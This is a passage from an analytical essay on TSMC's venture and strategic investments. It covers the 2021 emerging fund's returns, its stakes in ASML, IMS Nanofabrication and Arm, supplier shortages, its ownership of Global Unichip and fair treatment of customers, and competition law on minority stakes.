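| End of 2024 | $88 million | $98 million | $1.11 |
| End of 2025 | $99 million | $132 million | $1.34 |
| June 2026 | About $118 million | $272 million | About $2.30 |

A return of $2.30 for each dollar would be about 27% a year if TSMC's average dollar had been in the fund for three and a half years. That is very good for a fund that started in 2021, near a peak in startup prices. Many venture funds from that year were worth little more than their cost four years later.

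The table probably understates the return, because it leaves out profits that the fund has already paid to TSMC. The fund's Astera shares suggest that these profits were large. At Astera's price of about $130 at the end of 2024, even half of the fund's 1.49 million shares would have been worth about as much as the entire fund, so it had almost certainly sold most of them by then or passed them on to TSMC. If those sales brought TSMC even $50 million, its total return so far would be about $2.70 for each dollar invested.

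But the timing makes the result weaker evidence of skill. Almost four fifths of the gain still in the fund came in the first half of 2026, when the fund returned between 80% and 92%, depending on when TSMC paid in the new money. TSMC also owned large stakes in three listed Taiwanese chip companies at the start of that year. In the same six months, shares in Xintec, a packaging company, rose 106%, those in Global Unichip, which designs chips for other companies, rose 128%, and those in Vanguard rose about 135%. Three companies are a narrow benchmark, but chip shares in general rose sharply, and almost anyone with a portfolio of chip companies did well in those months.

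Much of the value is also still unrealized. TSMC's listed shares other than Vanguard were worth NT$2.5 billion in June 2026, and the 2021 emerging fund was worth NT$8.7 billion. Even if the fund held all of those shares, about 70% of its value was in private companies, cash or other assets. Private stakes are usually valued at the price set in the startup's latest funding round, and buyers may not pay that much if the boom ends.

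The fund's known sales in 2026 are small. It sold 59,071 shares in the chip designer Marvell in April and May for about $9.5 million, at a gain of about $5 million, according to PR Times' *Announcement by the Company on Behalf of its Subsidiary, Emerging Fund, L.P* (2026). A startup fund has little reason to buy shares in a company as large as Marvell, so the shares probably came from a takeover. VentureTech's funds had owned part of Innovium, a maker of network chips that Marvell bought with its own shares in 2021. Those funds may have passed on the Marvell shares when they closed.

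TSMC's accounts show a much larger gain, about NT$5.8 billion, on shares sold in the first half of 2026. More than 90% of it came from selling TSMC's last shares in Arm, which was already a large company, not a startup, when TSMC bought them. Wen-Yee Lee reported for Reuters that the Arm sale brought a gain of $174 million.

On this evidence, Zhang's description of the 2021 emerging fund's return so far as "exceptional" is fair, though Zhang made it at a very favorable time. At the end of 2025, support for that description would have depended mostly on whatever the fund had made from Astera. The fund's paper gain of about $154 million is still small for TSMC, equal to about 15 hours of its profit in the second quarter of 2026.

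The older VentureTech money did much worse. TSMC's capital in Fund III fell from $92.0 million at the end of 2022 to $66.1 million at the end of 2024, according to TSMC's 2024 annual report. The fund had apparently returned about $26 million, much of it probably from Growth Fund's Astera shares. But by then it had no assets left, so TSMC could not get back the other $66.1 million. Profits the fund paid out in earlier years may have made up for some of this, but unless they were large, TSMC lost money on Fund III despite having a stake in a startup as successful as Astera.

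Solar power probably caused most of that loss. In 2009, TSMC set up a division to find growth outside chips, and it soon agreed to buy 20% of Motech, a Taiwanese maker of solar cells, for about $193 million. In 2010, Fund III put $50 million into Stion, a Californian solar company whose technology TSMC licensed for its own panel factory in Taiwan. TSMC also built a factory for LED lighting. It expected its manufacturing skill to carry over, but Chinese producers were expanding fast and driving prices down, and TSMC had started too late and on too small a scale to match their costs. In 2015, it sold the lighting business to a Taiwanese competitor, Epistar, for about $26 million and stopped making solar panels. Stion closed in 2017. The Stion investment was many times larger than VentureTech's usual investment, and it went to an industry where TSMC knew less than its competitors. The new investment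 company's purpose would rule out a similar solar business, unless TSMC interprets "related ecosystem" very broadly.

### Do startups do better with a corporate investor?

A profit for TSMC does not mean that its money made the startups more successful. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compares American startups that had gone public with at least one corporate investor to those that had only ordinary venture investors. The startups with corporate investors produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, even though the companies were younger and less profitable when they listed. The paper suggests that this is because corporate investors understand the technology better and, without a venture fund's deadline, can be more patient with failed experiments.

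The first reason fits TSMC well. A startup designing for a new process needs to know how its circuits will behave once TSMC makes them, and TSMC's engineers know this best. However, TSMC gives technical support to customers whether or not it owns their shares. The benefit in the study may come from a close relationship with a large company, and a startup that uses TSMC as its foundry already has one.

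*The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) similarly found that corporate investments did about as well as those of independent venture firms, or better, when the startup's business was close to the investor's own, and less well when it wasn't. TSMC's record fits this pattern, since it did well with Astera, whose business was close to its own, and worse with Stion, whose business was not, although two companies prove very little.

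The main rival explanation is selection, since corporate investors may choose startups that would have done well anyway. Chemmanur and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar startups before and after they received their money, and still found an advantage. But two startups can look alike in a database when one has a much better design, and a chip company's engineers might well notice the difference. Selection could also make the advantage look smaller than it is, if the strongest startups turn down corporate money because they don't want to share their plans.

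Startups with more experienced venture investors are more likely to go public. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) estimated that these investors' better choice of companies mattered almost twice as much as the help they gave afterwards. His study was not about corporate investors, but selection probably matters for them too.

Selection seems the better explanation for most of TSMC's holdings. At the end of 2022, the 2021 emerging fund owned only about 2% or 3% each of Kinara, Empower Semiconductor and NeuReality, and each stake was worth $3 million to $5 million. Such small investments are unlikely to have decided whether the companies survived, especially when the companies had other investors with more money. SiMa.ai had a working chip before VentureTech invested. TSMC's name may have helped some of these startups raise money from others, which could matter more than the investment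 itself, but a founder can also impress investors by showing them a successful test run at TSMC.

TSMC could test this better than any academic because it knows which of its 1,500 startups taped out on time, whose first chips worked and who ordered wafers in volume. It could compare the startups VentureTech backed with those it seriously considered but turned down. If the two groups did equally well as customers, TSMC could still invest for the profit, but it would have little reason to expect its investments to bring in more wafer orders.

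## Stakes in suppliers: ASML, IMS Nanofabrication and Arm

TSMC had invested in its own suppliers before, so Parekh's statement, citing Nikkei Asia, that the new investment company would back them "for the first time" is wrong if taken literally. TSMC bought 5% of the machine maker ASML in 2012. In 2023, its board approved buying about 10% of IMS Nanofabrication, which makes tools for writing masks, and a small stake in the chip-design company Arm. The spending limits for the three purchases total about $1.6 billion, more than three times the new company's budget.

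AiSeek makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It contrasts the new fund, which can invest in suppliers, with the 2021 emerging fund, which was mainly for startups that wanted to use TSMC's advanced nodes. Investing in suppliers may well be new for a TSMC fund, though TSMC itself has done it before.

| Supplier | TSMC's stake | Price of the shares | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
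| ASML | 5% | €838 million | ASML's other shareholders |
| IMS Nanofabrication | About 10% | Up to $432.8 million | Intel |
| Arm | About 0.2% | Up to $100 million | SoftBank |

In all three cases, the money TSMC paid for shares went to other owners. Only ASML received money it could spend, through a separate payment for research.

### ASML and the machines it had not finished

In 2012, ASML was developing machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This light has less than a tenth the wavelength of the light in older machines, so an EUV machine can print a fine pattern in one pass instead of several. ASML was also working on machines for wafers 450 millimetres across, which have more than twice the area of the standard 300-millimetre wafer. Both projects were expensive and years from production.

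ASML's *Form 6-K* (2012) describes a programme in which its largest customers could together buy up to 25% of the company and would pay up to €1.38 billion towards its research over five years. Intel joined first, taking 15% and promising €829 million for research. TSMC followed in August with €838 million for a 5% stake and €276 million for research, according to a release from ASML (2012). Samsung took 3%, and the programme's totals imply that it paid about €275 million for research.

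The shares gave TSMC almost no power over ASML. ASML issued 20,992,625 shares to a Dutch foundation, which gave TSMC receipts for them. TSMC could vote only in exceptional circumstances. TSMC's *Material Contracts* also lists a lock-up of two and a half years, during which TSMC could not sell.

ASML then paid the money from the share sales to its other shareholders, at €9.18 a share, Silicon Semiconductor reported. The programme was meant to speed up research, but ASML told investors that it did not need its customers' cash and wanted them to share both the risk and the reward. A chipmaker that pays for ASML's research helps make ASML more profitable, partly at its own expense, because it will later buy the machines. If it owns shares, it gets some of that profit back.

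TSMC gained more from its ASML shares than it contributed to ASML's research. In January 2015, its chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said that TSMC was selling 21 million shares at €62.59 each, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Selling Sold ASML Stake* (2015). The total was about €1.3 billion, 57% more than TSMC had paid for them. The lock-up did not end until 1 May, so TSMC had probably agreed the price in advance. The Dutch financial regulator's register, in AFM's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, Ltd* (2015), shows that TSMC still held 12.8 million shares on 12 June, and it had sold them all by 8 October. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2015 reports a gain of NT$22.1 billion, or about $700 million, compared with a research contribution of roughly $330 million.

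TSMC would have made far more by keeping its 21 million ASML shares, which would have been worth more than €16 billion at the end of 2025, when they traded above €800. But it had not bought them as a long-term investment, and it kept funding the research after selling them. At the end of 2015 it still owed ASML €110 million for the next two years, according to TSMC's *Form 20-F* for 2015, and it made the last payment by September 2017.

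Only EUV succeeded of the two technologies. ASML paused the 450-millimetre work in late 2013 because its customers were no longer sure they wanted it, and chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers. EUV took longer than planned but became essential. TSMC began volume production with it in 2019, and ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines.

TSMC's agreement covered both larger wafers and EUV, but Intel had promised €553 million for the wafers, about the whole budget for that project. Most of TSMC's and Samsung's money therefore probably went to EUV, which was lucky or shrewd of TSMC. If all of it went there, the two companies tripled customers' funding for EUV research, from €277 million to about €830 million.

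A purchase contract could not easily have done this, because nobody in 2012 could promise when an EUV machine would be fast and reliable enough for a factory. Such contracts work well for machines that the supplier knows how to build. Intel did place advance orders for both kinds of machine, but it also paid for research. For TSMC, the research agreement did most of what a purchase contract could not. It was legally separate from the share purchase, so TSMC could have signed it without buying any shares. The shares added a claim on the profits if the research succeeded.

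It is harder to judge how much sooner EUV arrived because of the programme. ASML was already committed to the technology and had money of its own. It had aimed to bring out the next generation in the second half of the decade, and even with the customers' help, volume production began only near the end of it. The programme may have prevented a longer delay, and preventing one would have been worth far more to TSMC than €276 million, but there is no way to check.

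TSMC's competitors had the same access to the research results. Eric Meurice, ASML's chief executive, promised that the results would be open "to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions". The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron paid nothing into the programme and now use EUV too. Intel paid three times as much as TSMC for research but began making chips in volume with EUV about four years after TSMC did. TSMC gained its advantage by learning fastest how to use the machines, and its shareholding had little to do with that.

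### IMS, a supplier that belonged to a competitor

IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company, makes machines that write patterns onto masks. An EUV mask has so much fine detail that drawing it with a single electron beam can take days, so IMS's machines use hundreds of thousands of beams at once. TSMC makes its own masks and had worked with IMS for more than a decade, so IMS was a direct supplier.

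IMS Nanofabrication was a subsidiary of Intel, which competes with TSMC for foundry customers. Intel first invested in IMS in 2009 and bought the rest in 2015. In June 2023, Intel agreed to sell about 20% to the investment firm Bain Capital. On 12 September, the board of TSMC (2023) approved buying another 10% from Intel for up to $432.8 million. Both sales valued IMS at about $4.3 billion. Intel kept majority ownership and said IMS would continue to operate as a standalone subsidiary.

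TSMC could have ordered machines and agreed delivery dates without owning any of IMS, but Intel's control of the company was a harder problem. Intel could have slowed IMS's expansion, put its own factories first in the queue or sold IMS to a less friendly owner. Evertiq's *Intel to sell minority stake in IMS to TSMC* reports that the two sales gave IMS "increased independence". This is plausible because a majority owner usually has to treat outside shareholders fairly, and a company valued at $4.3 billion has a lot to lose by driving away its customers. But Intel could still outvote Bain and TSMC together, and the companies announced no board seat, veto or supply guarantee for TSMC, so the protection may have been modest for the price.

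Intel probably gained at least as much as TSMC. It received up to $433 million from TSMC, on top of roughly $860 million from Bain, while it was spending heavily on factories to compete with TSMC. Samsung and other mask makers also stood to benefit from a more independent IMS, and they paid nothing. As with ASML, TSMC paid for improvements at a supplier that its rivals could also use, but in the IMS deal the money went to a rival.

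### Arm, a supplier mainly to TSMC's customers

At the same meeting, TSMC's board approved up to $100 million for shares in Arm at the price of its public offering. Arm's circuit designs are in nearly every smartphone and a growing number of data-centre processors, many of which TSMC makes. Arm is therefore upstream of TSMC, but chip designers pay for most of its licences. It is the weakest of the three counterexamples to the claim because it isn't much of a supplier to TSMC itself.

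A few days earlier, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had given reporters a very general reason for buying: Arm was an important part of the ecosystem for TSMC and its customers (Taipei Times, 2023). *TSMC to invest up to $100 million in Arm Holdings' IPO* (Shen, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We want it to be successful, we want it to be healthy."

The shares do not appear to have helped with that. The offering valued Arm at about $55 billion, so TSMC's $100 million bought less than 0.2% of the company. Arm's owner, SoftBank, sold all the shares in the offering and kept the proceeds. Malay Mail (2023) reported that the sale would raise almost $5 billion, and TSMC's purchase was about 2% of that. Large customers' support may have reassured other investors, but Arm would have listed without TSMC.

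TSMC also got nothing that its rivals could not get. Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet, AMD and Intel also agreed to back the offering, and anyone could buy Arm's shares on the stock exchange afterwards. A contract to work with Arm on designs for a new process node would have been of more practical benefit to TSMC, which already had that kind of relationship with Arm.

TSMC made money on its Arm shares. It sold the last of them in 2026 at a gain of $174 million. Even if those shares had cost the full $100 million, TSMC would have received about 2.7 times what it paid. Arm's designs were at least as important to its customers in 2026 as in 2023, so the sale suggests that TSMC never thought it needed the shares to protect its relationship with Arm.

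### What would be new in 2026

In all three deals, TSMC accepted someone else's offer. ASML designed its own programme, Intel was selling part of IMS, and SoftBank was listing Arm. A permanent investment company could look for suppliers that are not for sale and have not asked for help. It could also make deals too small to take to the full board, which held a special meeting for IMS and Arm two days before Arm's shares began trading.

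The fund could also back much younger suppliers. ASML had almost 8,000 employees in 2012, IMS had been selling its machines for years, and Arm was one of the best-known companies in the industry. None of them needed TSMC's money to survive, but a young company with a promising material and no sales might.

Buying new shares in startups would change where the money goes, because the startups would keep the cash. TSMC would also take a different kind of risk. It could sell its ASML and Arm shares on a stock exchange whenever it was free to do so, but a stake in a small private supplier may have no buyer for years.

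IO+ describes the new investment company as a change from TSMC's earlier practice of manufacturing for other companies without investing heavily in them. That is truer of TSMC's dealings with chip designers than with suppliers. In 2012, when TSMC was much smaller, it committed €1.1 billion to ASML for shares and research. If the new company puts half of its money into suppliers, that will be about a sixth of what TSMC put into ASML.

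### The shortages behind the interest in suppliers

TSMC is building so many factories at once that its suppliers cannot keep up. Cliff Hou, a deputy co-chief operating officer, told an industry conference in September 2026 that TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past. Hou said even this was not enough to meet demand, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026).

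Hou also said that for every 100 machines TSMC thought at the end of 2025 it would need, it wanted 150 a quarter later and 190 by July. *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026) gives a lower figure of 125 for the first quarter but the same 190 for July. No toolmaker could have planned for such an increase. Some of these machines contain thousands of parts from hundreds of companies, and a toolmaker can't double its output in half a year unless all of those companies do the same.

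C.C. Wei had described the same problem in June. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips, and that the toolmakers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. "Restrictions are everywhere," Wei said. A month later, Wendell Huang forecast no bottlenecks. Both men may have been right, because TSMC is the largest buyer of many of these machines and can often get them before other chipmakers do, though at a higher price.

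The shortage continued in late November, when DIGITIMES reported that advanced production capacity still fell short of demand. There is less public evidence of a materials shortage. In June, Wei mostly cited finished components, such as memory, cooling systems and power supplies, rather than the chemicals and gases that a fab uses. One clear exception is a fine glass cloth, scarce since 2025, that is used in the packages of AI chips. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most of it.

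The new investment company is unlikely to relieve these shortages soon. If it makes its first investments in 2027, a supplier that uses the money to build a production line might not deliver anything until 2028 or 2029. TSMC would also have to test the product at length before using it, because a slightly impure chemical can ruin thousands of wafers. Wei expects strong demand to last until 2029 or 2030, so the extra supply could still be useful, but it would arrive not long before that period ends.

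### Which suppliers $500 million could affect

The fund is too small to buy a sizable stake in a large toolmaker. Even another 10% of IMS, at its 2023 valuation, would use almost nine tenths of the budget. Some component makers are just as expensive. In 2016, ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss business that makes the optics for its machines.

The budget is a better fit for smaller companies that make parts for the toolmakers, such as valves, ceramics or power supplies. A new production line at such a company might cost $20 million to $60 million. TSMC buys the finished machine and may have no contract with the company that makes a missing part, so a stake could also give it a direct link that its usual contracts do not.

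But many of these companies probably hesitate to expand because they fear that the boom will end, not because they lack cash. Suppose a component maker could build a line for $60 million that would earn $20 million a year until the boom ends. The line would make a profit of $40 million if the boom lasted five years, but lose $20 million if it lasted two. If TSMC paid a third of the cost in return for a third of the earnings, the other owners would lose about $13 million in a two-year boom and gain about $27 million in a five-year one. If TSMC or the toolmaker instead guaranteed three years of orders, the line would break even in a two-year boom, and the owners would keep the full $40 million profit from a five-year one.

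For an established supplier, guaranteed orders are usually more attractive than a new shareholder. TSMC's 2017 accounts mention long-term agreements with several makers of silicon wafers that set minimum quantities and prices. Such agreements cost nothing at the start, although TSMC can end up paying for wafers it doesn't need. They are also funded from TSMC's purchasing budget, which is many times larger than the $500 million fund.

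Small suppliers that want to follow TSMC abroad often need cash. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona capex draws Taiwanese capital* that TSMC's expansion in Arizona is speeding up the move of equipment and materials companies to the United States. A Taiwanese chemicals company with one factory may struggle to pay for a second in a country where building costs far more, but it can seek funding from sources other than TSMC. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan fund launches US$800M guarantee plan for US investment* that Taiwan's National Development Fund, a large shareholder in TSMC, has committed $800 million to guarantee loans for local companies investing in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* describes another plan to help small manufacturers in the same supply chain. A company that can get a guaranteed loan has little reason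 to give up shares as well.

The investment company could probably make the most difference to young firms with a new machine or material that does not yet work well enough to sell. These firms have nothing to deliver, so a guarantee of orders would not help them, and banks rarely lend to them. One example is xLight, a Californian startup developing a new light source for EUV machines, in which the US government agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million. TSMC could not make many investments of that size, but unlike a government, it could let a startup test its product in a working fab and correct its faults before other customers see it.

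A startup supplier backed by the fund would be in a similar position to ASML's EUV program in 2012, on a much smaller scale. TSMC might want to use the new product before Samsung or Intel, and a startup short of money might agree. But a supplier that can sell to only one foundry will grow more slowly and have less to spend on its next product. ASML's promise to sell to everyone helped it pay for further work on its machines, and TSMC still moved ahead of Samsung and Intel.

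## Global Unichip and the equal treatment of customers

TSMC already owns about a third of Global Unichip (GUC), a Hsinchu company that designs chips for other companies and has TSMC make them. GUC's rivals, including Alchip of Taipei, also depend on TSMC for production. If TSMC favoured companies it had invested in over its other customers, the evidence would most likely appear at GUC. The public figures show little sign of such favouritism, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out. The new investment company could create the same conflict with many startups at once.

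### What TSMC promised in 1987

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC attributes its customers' trust to a commitment it made when it opened, "to never compete with its customers". It says it has kept this promise because it has never designed, made or marketed chips "under its own name".

GUC designs chips that its clients sell as their own, so it does not break the promise as TSMC words it. TSMC also did not promise not to own shares in chip designers, or to give every customer the same price and the same priority. It came closer to promising fairness in the list of values in its 2019 annual report, where it wrote of its customers that "we value their ability to compete as we value our own".

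Designers care about this because they have to tell the foundry a great deal about a chip to have it made. TSMC's engineers may start helping with the circuits a year or more before the tape-out. The finished design files show how large the chip is, how much memory it holds and how it connects to the other chips in its package. The wafer orders show how many chips the designer expects to sell, and when. A competitor who saw only the orders could move its own launch forward or cut its prices the month before the designer's launch.

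Samsung has never been able to make the same promise. It manufactured Apple's phone processors while selling phones that competed with the iPhone. In 2014, during a long patent fight with Samsung, Apple began moving that work to TSMC. The rivalry was probably only part of the reason, because TSMC's technology was also very good. Apple was TSMC's largest customer for about a decade.

### TSMC's third of GUC

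TSMC bought 52% of GUC in January 2003. GUC listed on the Taiwan Stock Exchange in 2006, and by February 2025 TSMC's stake had fallen to about 34.8%, according to TSMC's Form 20-F for 2024. GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Handbook* (2026) lists the stake as 34.84% in March 2026. TSMC classes GUC as an associate, the accounting term for a company an investor can influence but does not control.

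Four of GUC's nine directors represent TSMC. Shareholders elected them on 21 May, according to Washinmura's *3443 Global Unichip Corp. (GUC) Board Election Results* (2026). They are Sean Tai, GUC's president; Lie-Szu Juang, who was GUC's vice chairman before the election; Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer; and L.C. Lu, the TSMC vice president responsible for its design and technology platform. The other five directors are independent, although one, Kenneth Kin, used to run TSMC's worldwide sales and marketing.

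Lu's seat is the most delicate of these. The design platform group prepares the rules and tools that TSMC's customers use to design their chips, so Lu probably hears early what many of them are planning. GUC's board has to consider how to win design work against some of those customers. Broadcom and Marvell, both TSMC customers, do similar work to GUC's on a much larger scale.

GUC's revenue in 2025 was NT$34.1 billion, or about $1.1 billion. A quarter of it came from design work and the rest from goods, mainly finished chips that GUC ordered from TSMC for its clients. Sales of goods are growing faster than design work but have a lower margin. GUC's gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8% in 2025, and its profit rose only 9% while its revenue rose 36%.

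TSMC's sales to GUC rose 121% in 2025, from NT$14.1 billion to NT$31.1 billion, according to TSMC's accounts. Their share of TSMC's revenue rose from 0.5% to 0.8%. TSMC's total revenue grew 32% that year, and advanced capacity was short. From these figures alone, a rival might suspect that TSMC favored GUC.

But TSMC's sales to its largest customer, Nvidia, rose 106% in the same year, and TSMC owns no Nvidia shares. AI demand is a simpler explanation for both. GUC also seems to have committed money early. At the end of 2024, its clients had paid it NT$9.3 billion in advance, and it had prepaid NT$5.6 billion for its own purchases, probably mostly to TSMC. GUC's inventories then grew by NT$7.4 billion during 2025, so some of the wafers TSMC sold it had not yet reached clients by the end of that year.

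There is also no sign that TSMC sells wafers to Global Unichip (GUC) at a discount. TSMC's accounts list its dealings with related companies, with columns for abnormal prices and payment terms, and those columns are blank for GUC. GUC's thin margin on finished chips is consistent with its paying normal prices. In a shortage, however, rivals would worry less about the price GUC pays than about whether it gets its wafers before they do.

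TSMC's share of GUC's 2025 profit was NT$1.3 billion (about $42 million), which is tiny by TSMC's standards. But GUC has been a very good investment. The shares TSMC now holds cost it NT$387 million, and it would receive NT$934 million from the dividend GUC proposed for 2025 alone.

### GUC and Alchip at the same foundry

Alchip does much the same work as GUC, but TSMC is not a major shareholder. In 2020 Alchip's revenue was about NT$7 billion, roughly half of GUC's. By 2024 it was about NT$52 billion, twice GUC's, largely because of AI chips that TSMC made. Given that growth, TSMC is unlikely to have been holding back GUC's competitors.

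The two companies' fortunes then reversed. In 2025 GUC had a record year, while Alchip's revenue fell sharply because large orders for one generation of chips ended before the next was ready. Someone could use the 2025 results alone to argue that TSMC favored GUC, or the 2024 results alone to argue that it favored Alchip. Design companies of this size depend on a few projects, so their sales rise and fall sharply with each one. Yu (2026) reported in *AI server tracker* that Taiwan's custom-chip design companies all had higher revenue in August 2026 than a year earlier, but were at very different stages of the cycle.

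Both companies also have access to TSMC's newest nodes. GUC finished its design process for 2-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2025 and had a working test chip in the third. Alchip began offering 2-nanometre design services at about the same time. Both belong to a group of eight partners that TSMC approves to take a client's chip from design to delivery. TSMC has another 29 approved design partners, according to its annual report.

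GUC may have an advantage with TSMC's less familiar technologies. It says it is an industry leader in adopting two of them, one that builds optical connections into a chip's package and another that regulates the chip's voltage inside the package. Learning such a technology a year early could help a design company more than extra wafers would, because the first clients who want it would have few other companies to choose from. But TSMC needs someone to try its inventions first, and GUC's claim to leadership is partly advertising.

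The comparison therefore shows that TSMC did not cripple Alchip, but not how fast Alchip would have grown if TSMC had treated the two companies identically. Large cloud companies also often negotiate with TSMC themselves, so a design company's sales may depend more on its clients' bargaining power than on its own. A proper test would use TSMC's unpublished records to compare how many wafers each company requested and received at each node, how long it waited and when it first got the design rules.

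*MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch* (Chen, 2026) reported talk in June of a tie-up between GUC and MediaTek, a large Taiwanese designer of phone chips that has moved into custom AI chips. MediaTek is also a major TSMC customer. A deal could make the conflict more awkward by leaving TSMC as part-owner of a business allied with one big customer and competing with several others.

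### Would TSMC's startups get wafers first?

The new investment company could give TSMC a reason to give priority to the startups it funds. If 25 startups each needed 500 wafers a year, they would use 12,500 of the more than 17 million that TSMC can make, or less than 0.1%. Their share of the newest nodes would be higher, but still too small to affect Nvidia. It might very quickly affect a startup competing with one of the 25, because that startup could be asking for the same 500 wafers.

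A minority stake gives TSMC only a weak financial reason to favor a startup over other customers. Suppose TSMC owns 5% of a startup and charges it $20,000 for a wafer, and the startup makes a $10,000 profit on the chips from that wafer. TSMC's share of the profit is $500. A competing startup could match that by paying 2.5% more for the wafer.

Timely production can also raise a company's value, which matters more to a venture investor than one year's profit. If receiving wafers early added $500 million to a startup's value, TSMC's 5% stake would gain $25 million. That gain could establish the career of whoever manages the investments, though it would be insignificant to TSMC.

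TSMC would be risking far more. Its two largest customers, Nvidia and Apple, paid it about $44 billion in 2025. If they moved just 1% of their orders elsewhere because they no longer trusted TSMC, it would lose about $440 million in annual sales, almost as much as the investment company's budget.

This is a good reason to expect fair treatment for Nvidia and Apple, but a much weaker one for small customers, who would bear most of the harm from favouritism. TSMC makes about 70% of the world's foundry chips, so a startup that suspects it lost its place to a favoured competitor may have nowhere else to go. The largest customers might not mind, since they would lose nothing.

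A foundry also has sensible reasons to favour customers who order more, commit earlier or pay in advance, so equal treatment cannot mean equal places in the queue. TSMC could instead promise to ignore whether it owns shares in a customer. It could keep its investment staff out of allocation meetings and let an outside auditor compare the waiting times of the startups it has invested in with those of similar customers. Both measures would cost very little, and the audit would give small customers evidence that they cannot collect themselves.

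### Keeping customers' plans apart

An investment team needs to know which products will succeed, and much of the best information about that is in the customer files TSMC holds. Suppose a startup asks for $10 million to develop a networking chip, and TSMC's engineers know that Nvidia's next processor will do the same job without a separate chip. If the investment team hears this, it will turn the startup down, and the startup or its other investors might guess why. If the team doesn't hear it, TSMC may lose the $10 million.

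TSMC should much prefer to lose the $10 million. But that means giving up some of its advantage in choosing startups, because it cannot use customers' secrets to choose them and also assure those customers that their secrets are safe.

TSMC already has policies to ensure that only authorised staff can see a particular customer's engineering and production data, according to its annual report. It spent more than NT$1 billion, or about $32 million, on information security in 2025, and more than 1,000 employees took part in that work. The same year, Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process after the company's controls detected unusual access to its files.

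Access controls work poorly for an investment company because a senior executive may have a legitimate reason to see information from both the customer and investment sides. Kevin Zhang runs global sales and has also represented the new fund in public. Lu helps customers design their chips and sits on GUC's board. They break no rule by having both kinds of information, but they can't forget what they learned in one role when they act in the other.

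The usual solution is to separate the investment staff from those who work with customers. The investment staff would see only what a startup chose to show them, and an executive who knew about a competing product would stay out of the decision. TSMC could go further and hire outside managers, which a customer such as Nvidia would trust more than a barrier within TSMC.

### Why startups take money from companies they fear

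Startups have a related worry about their investors, who see their plans, prices and remaining cash. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined corporate investments in young companies in five American technology industries over 25 years. The "sharks" were corporations that could easily misuse a startup's technology. Startups took the risk when they needed money and manufacturing, which established companies are unusually good at providing. They were also more willing when they could protect themselves by keeping secrets or by waiting until they were further along to form the relationship.

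Manufacturing is what TSMC offers, so the study suggests that many chip startups would accept its money despite their fears. The defences apply less well to a foundry. Secrecy is of limited use because the foundry has to see a design to make it. Waiting works better, because a startup whose chip is already on sale has less to hide. But by then it has paid for its first tape-out, which is when TSMC's investment would have helped most.

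*Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) found that corporations were less likely to invest in startups from their own industry when patents and similar rights gave weak protection, probably because a founder who must describe an invention to attract an investor may lose it. Patents can protect a new circuit reasonably well, but not a launch date or a list of likely customers.

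TSMC is a less obvious threat than most corporate investors because it sells no chips of its own. A startup has more reason to fear that its plans will reach Global Unichip or one of TSMC's large customers. A founder could reduce that risk by giving TSMC no board seat, keeping technical details out of investor reports and specifying in the contract who may read those reports. TSMC would have little reason to refuse these terms if it wants the shares mainly to build a relationship.

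### Freedom to use another foundry

TSMC might also press a startup not to take its business to Samsung or Intel. It could ask for a written commitment, release part of its investment only after the startup tapes out a chip at TSMC, or just make its disappointment clear.

Most startups would use one foundry for their first chip anyway. The freedom to leave becomes valuable with the next chip, even if the startup stays. Suppose it plans to buy 5,000 wafers a year at $20,000 each, for a total of $100 million. If a serious offer from Samsung persuaded TSMC to cut its price by 5%, the startup would save $5 million a year. Over two years, the savings would equal a $10 million investment. The startup already gives up shares in return for the investment, so agreeing to use only TSMC as well would probably be giving up too much.

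A startup's other shareholders would have good reason to resist such an agreement, since it could deter potential buyers. Ayar Labs, for example, took money from both GlobalFoundries and TSMC's venture firm.

GUC's purchases from TSMC in 2025 equalled about 94% of its cost of sales and its increase in inventories combined, which leaves little room for another foundry. Alchip also relies on TSMC for its advanced chips, and TSMC's technology is enough to explain both companies' reliance, so GUC need not be a counterexample.

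TSMC has little use for exclusive agreements while it has more orders than it can fill. It will be more tempted to seek them when its new fabs open, especially if demand has slowed by then and Samsung or Intel has a competitive process. A startup that signs with the fund in 2027 should therefore get its freedom to choose a foundry in writing, even if nobody at TSMC seems interested in limiting it.

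### Competition law and minority stakes

Competition authorities can object to the purchase of a stake or to what the owner does with it. Most of the new fund's purchases would probably be too small to need approval, but the rules on conduct apply to stakes of any size.

| Jurisdiction | Buying a minority stake | Treatment of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Large companies must notify the authority if a stake reaches one third of the shares or gives control of the business | A monopolist may not abuse its position, and unjustified discrimination that restricts competition is illegal |
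| European Union | EU merger approval applies only if the buyer gains control, alone or with others | A dominant company may not abuse its position, for instance by imposing unequal terms that put some customers at a disadvantage |
| United States | Buyers must report many purchases above about $130 million, and the authorities can challenge smaller ones that may substantially reduce competition | A company may not gain or keep a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors |

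TSMC's share of the foundry market is well above 50%, the level at which European courts normally presume dominance and Taiwanese law can treat a single company as a monopolist. TSMC could argue for its wider "Foundry 2.0" definition of the market, under which its share is 40%. An authority investigating a startup's complaint would more likely look at the advanced nodes the startup needs, where TSMC's share is higher than in the foundry market as a whole.

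TSMC's stake in GUC is just above Taiwan's one-third threshold, but TSMC has held it for more than 20 years and has reduced it from 52%. The fund's stakes would probably be far below that threshold.

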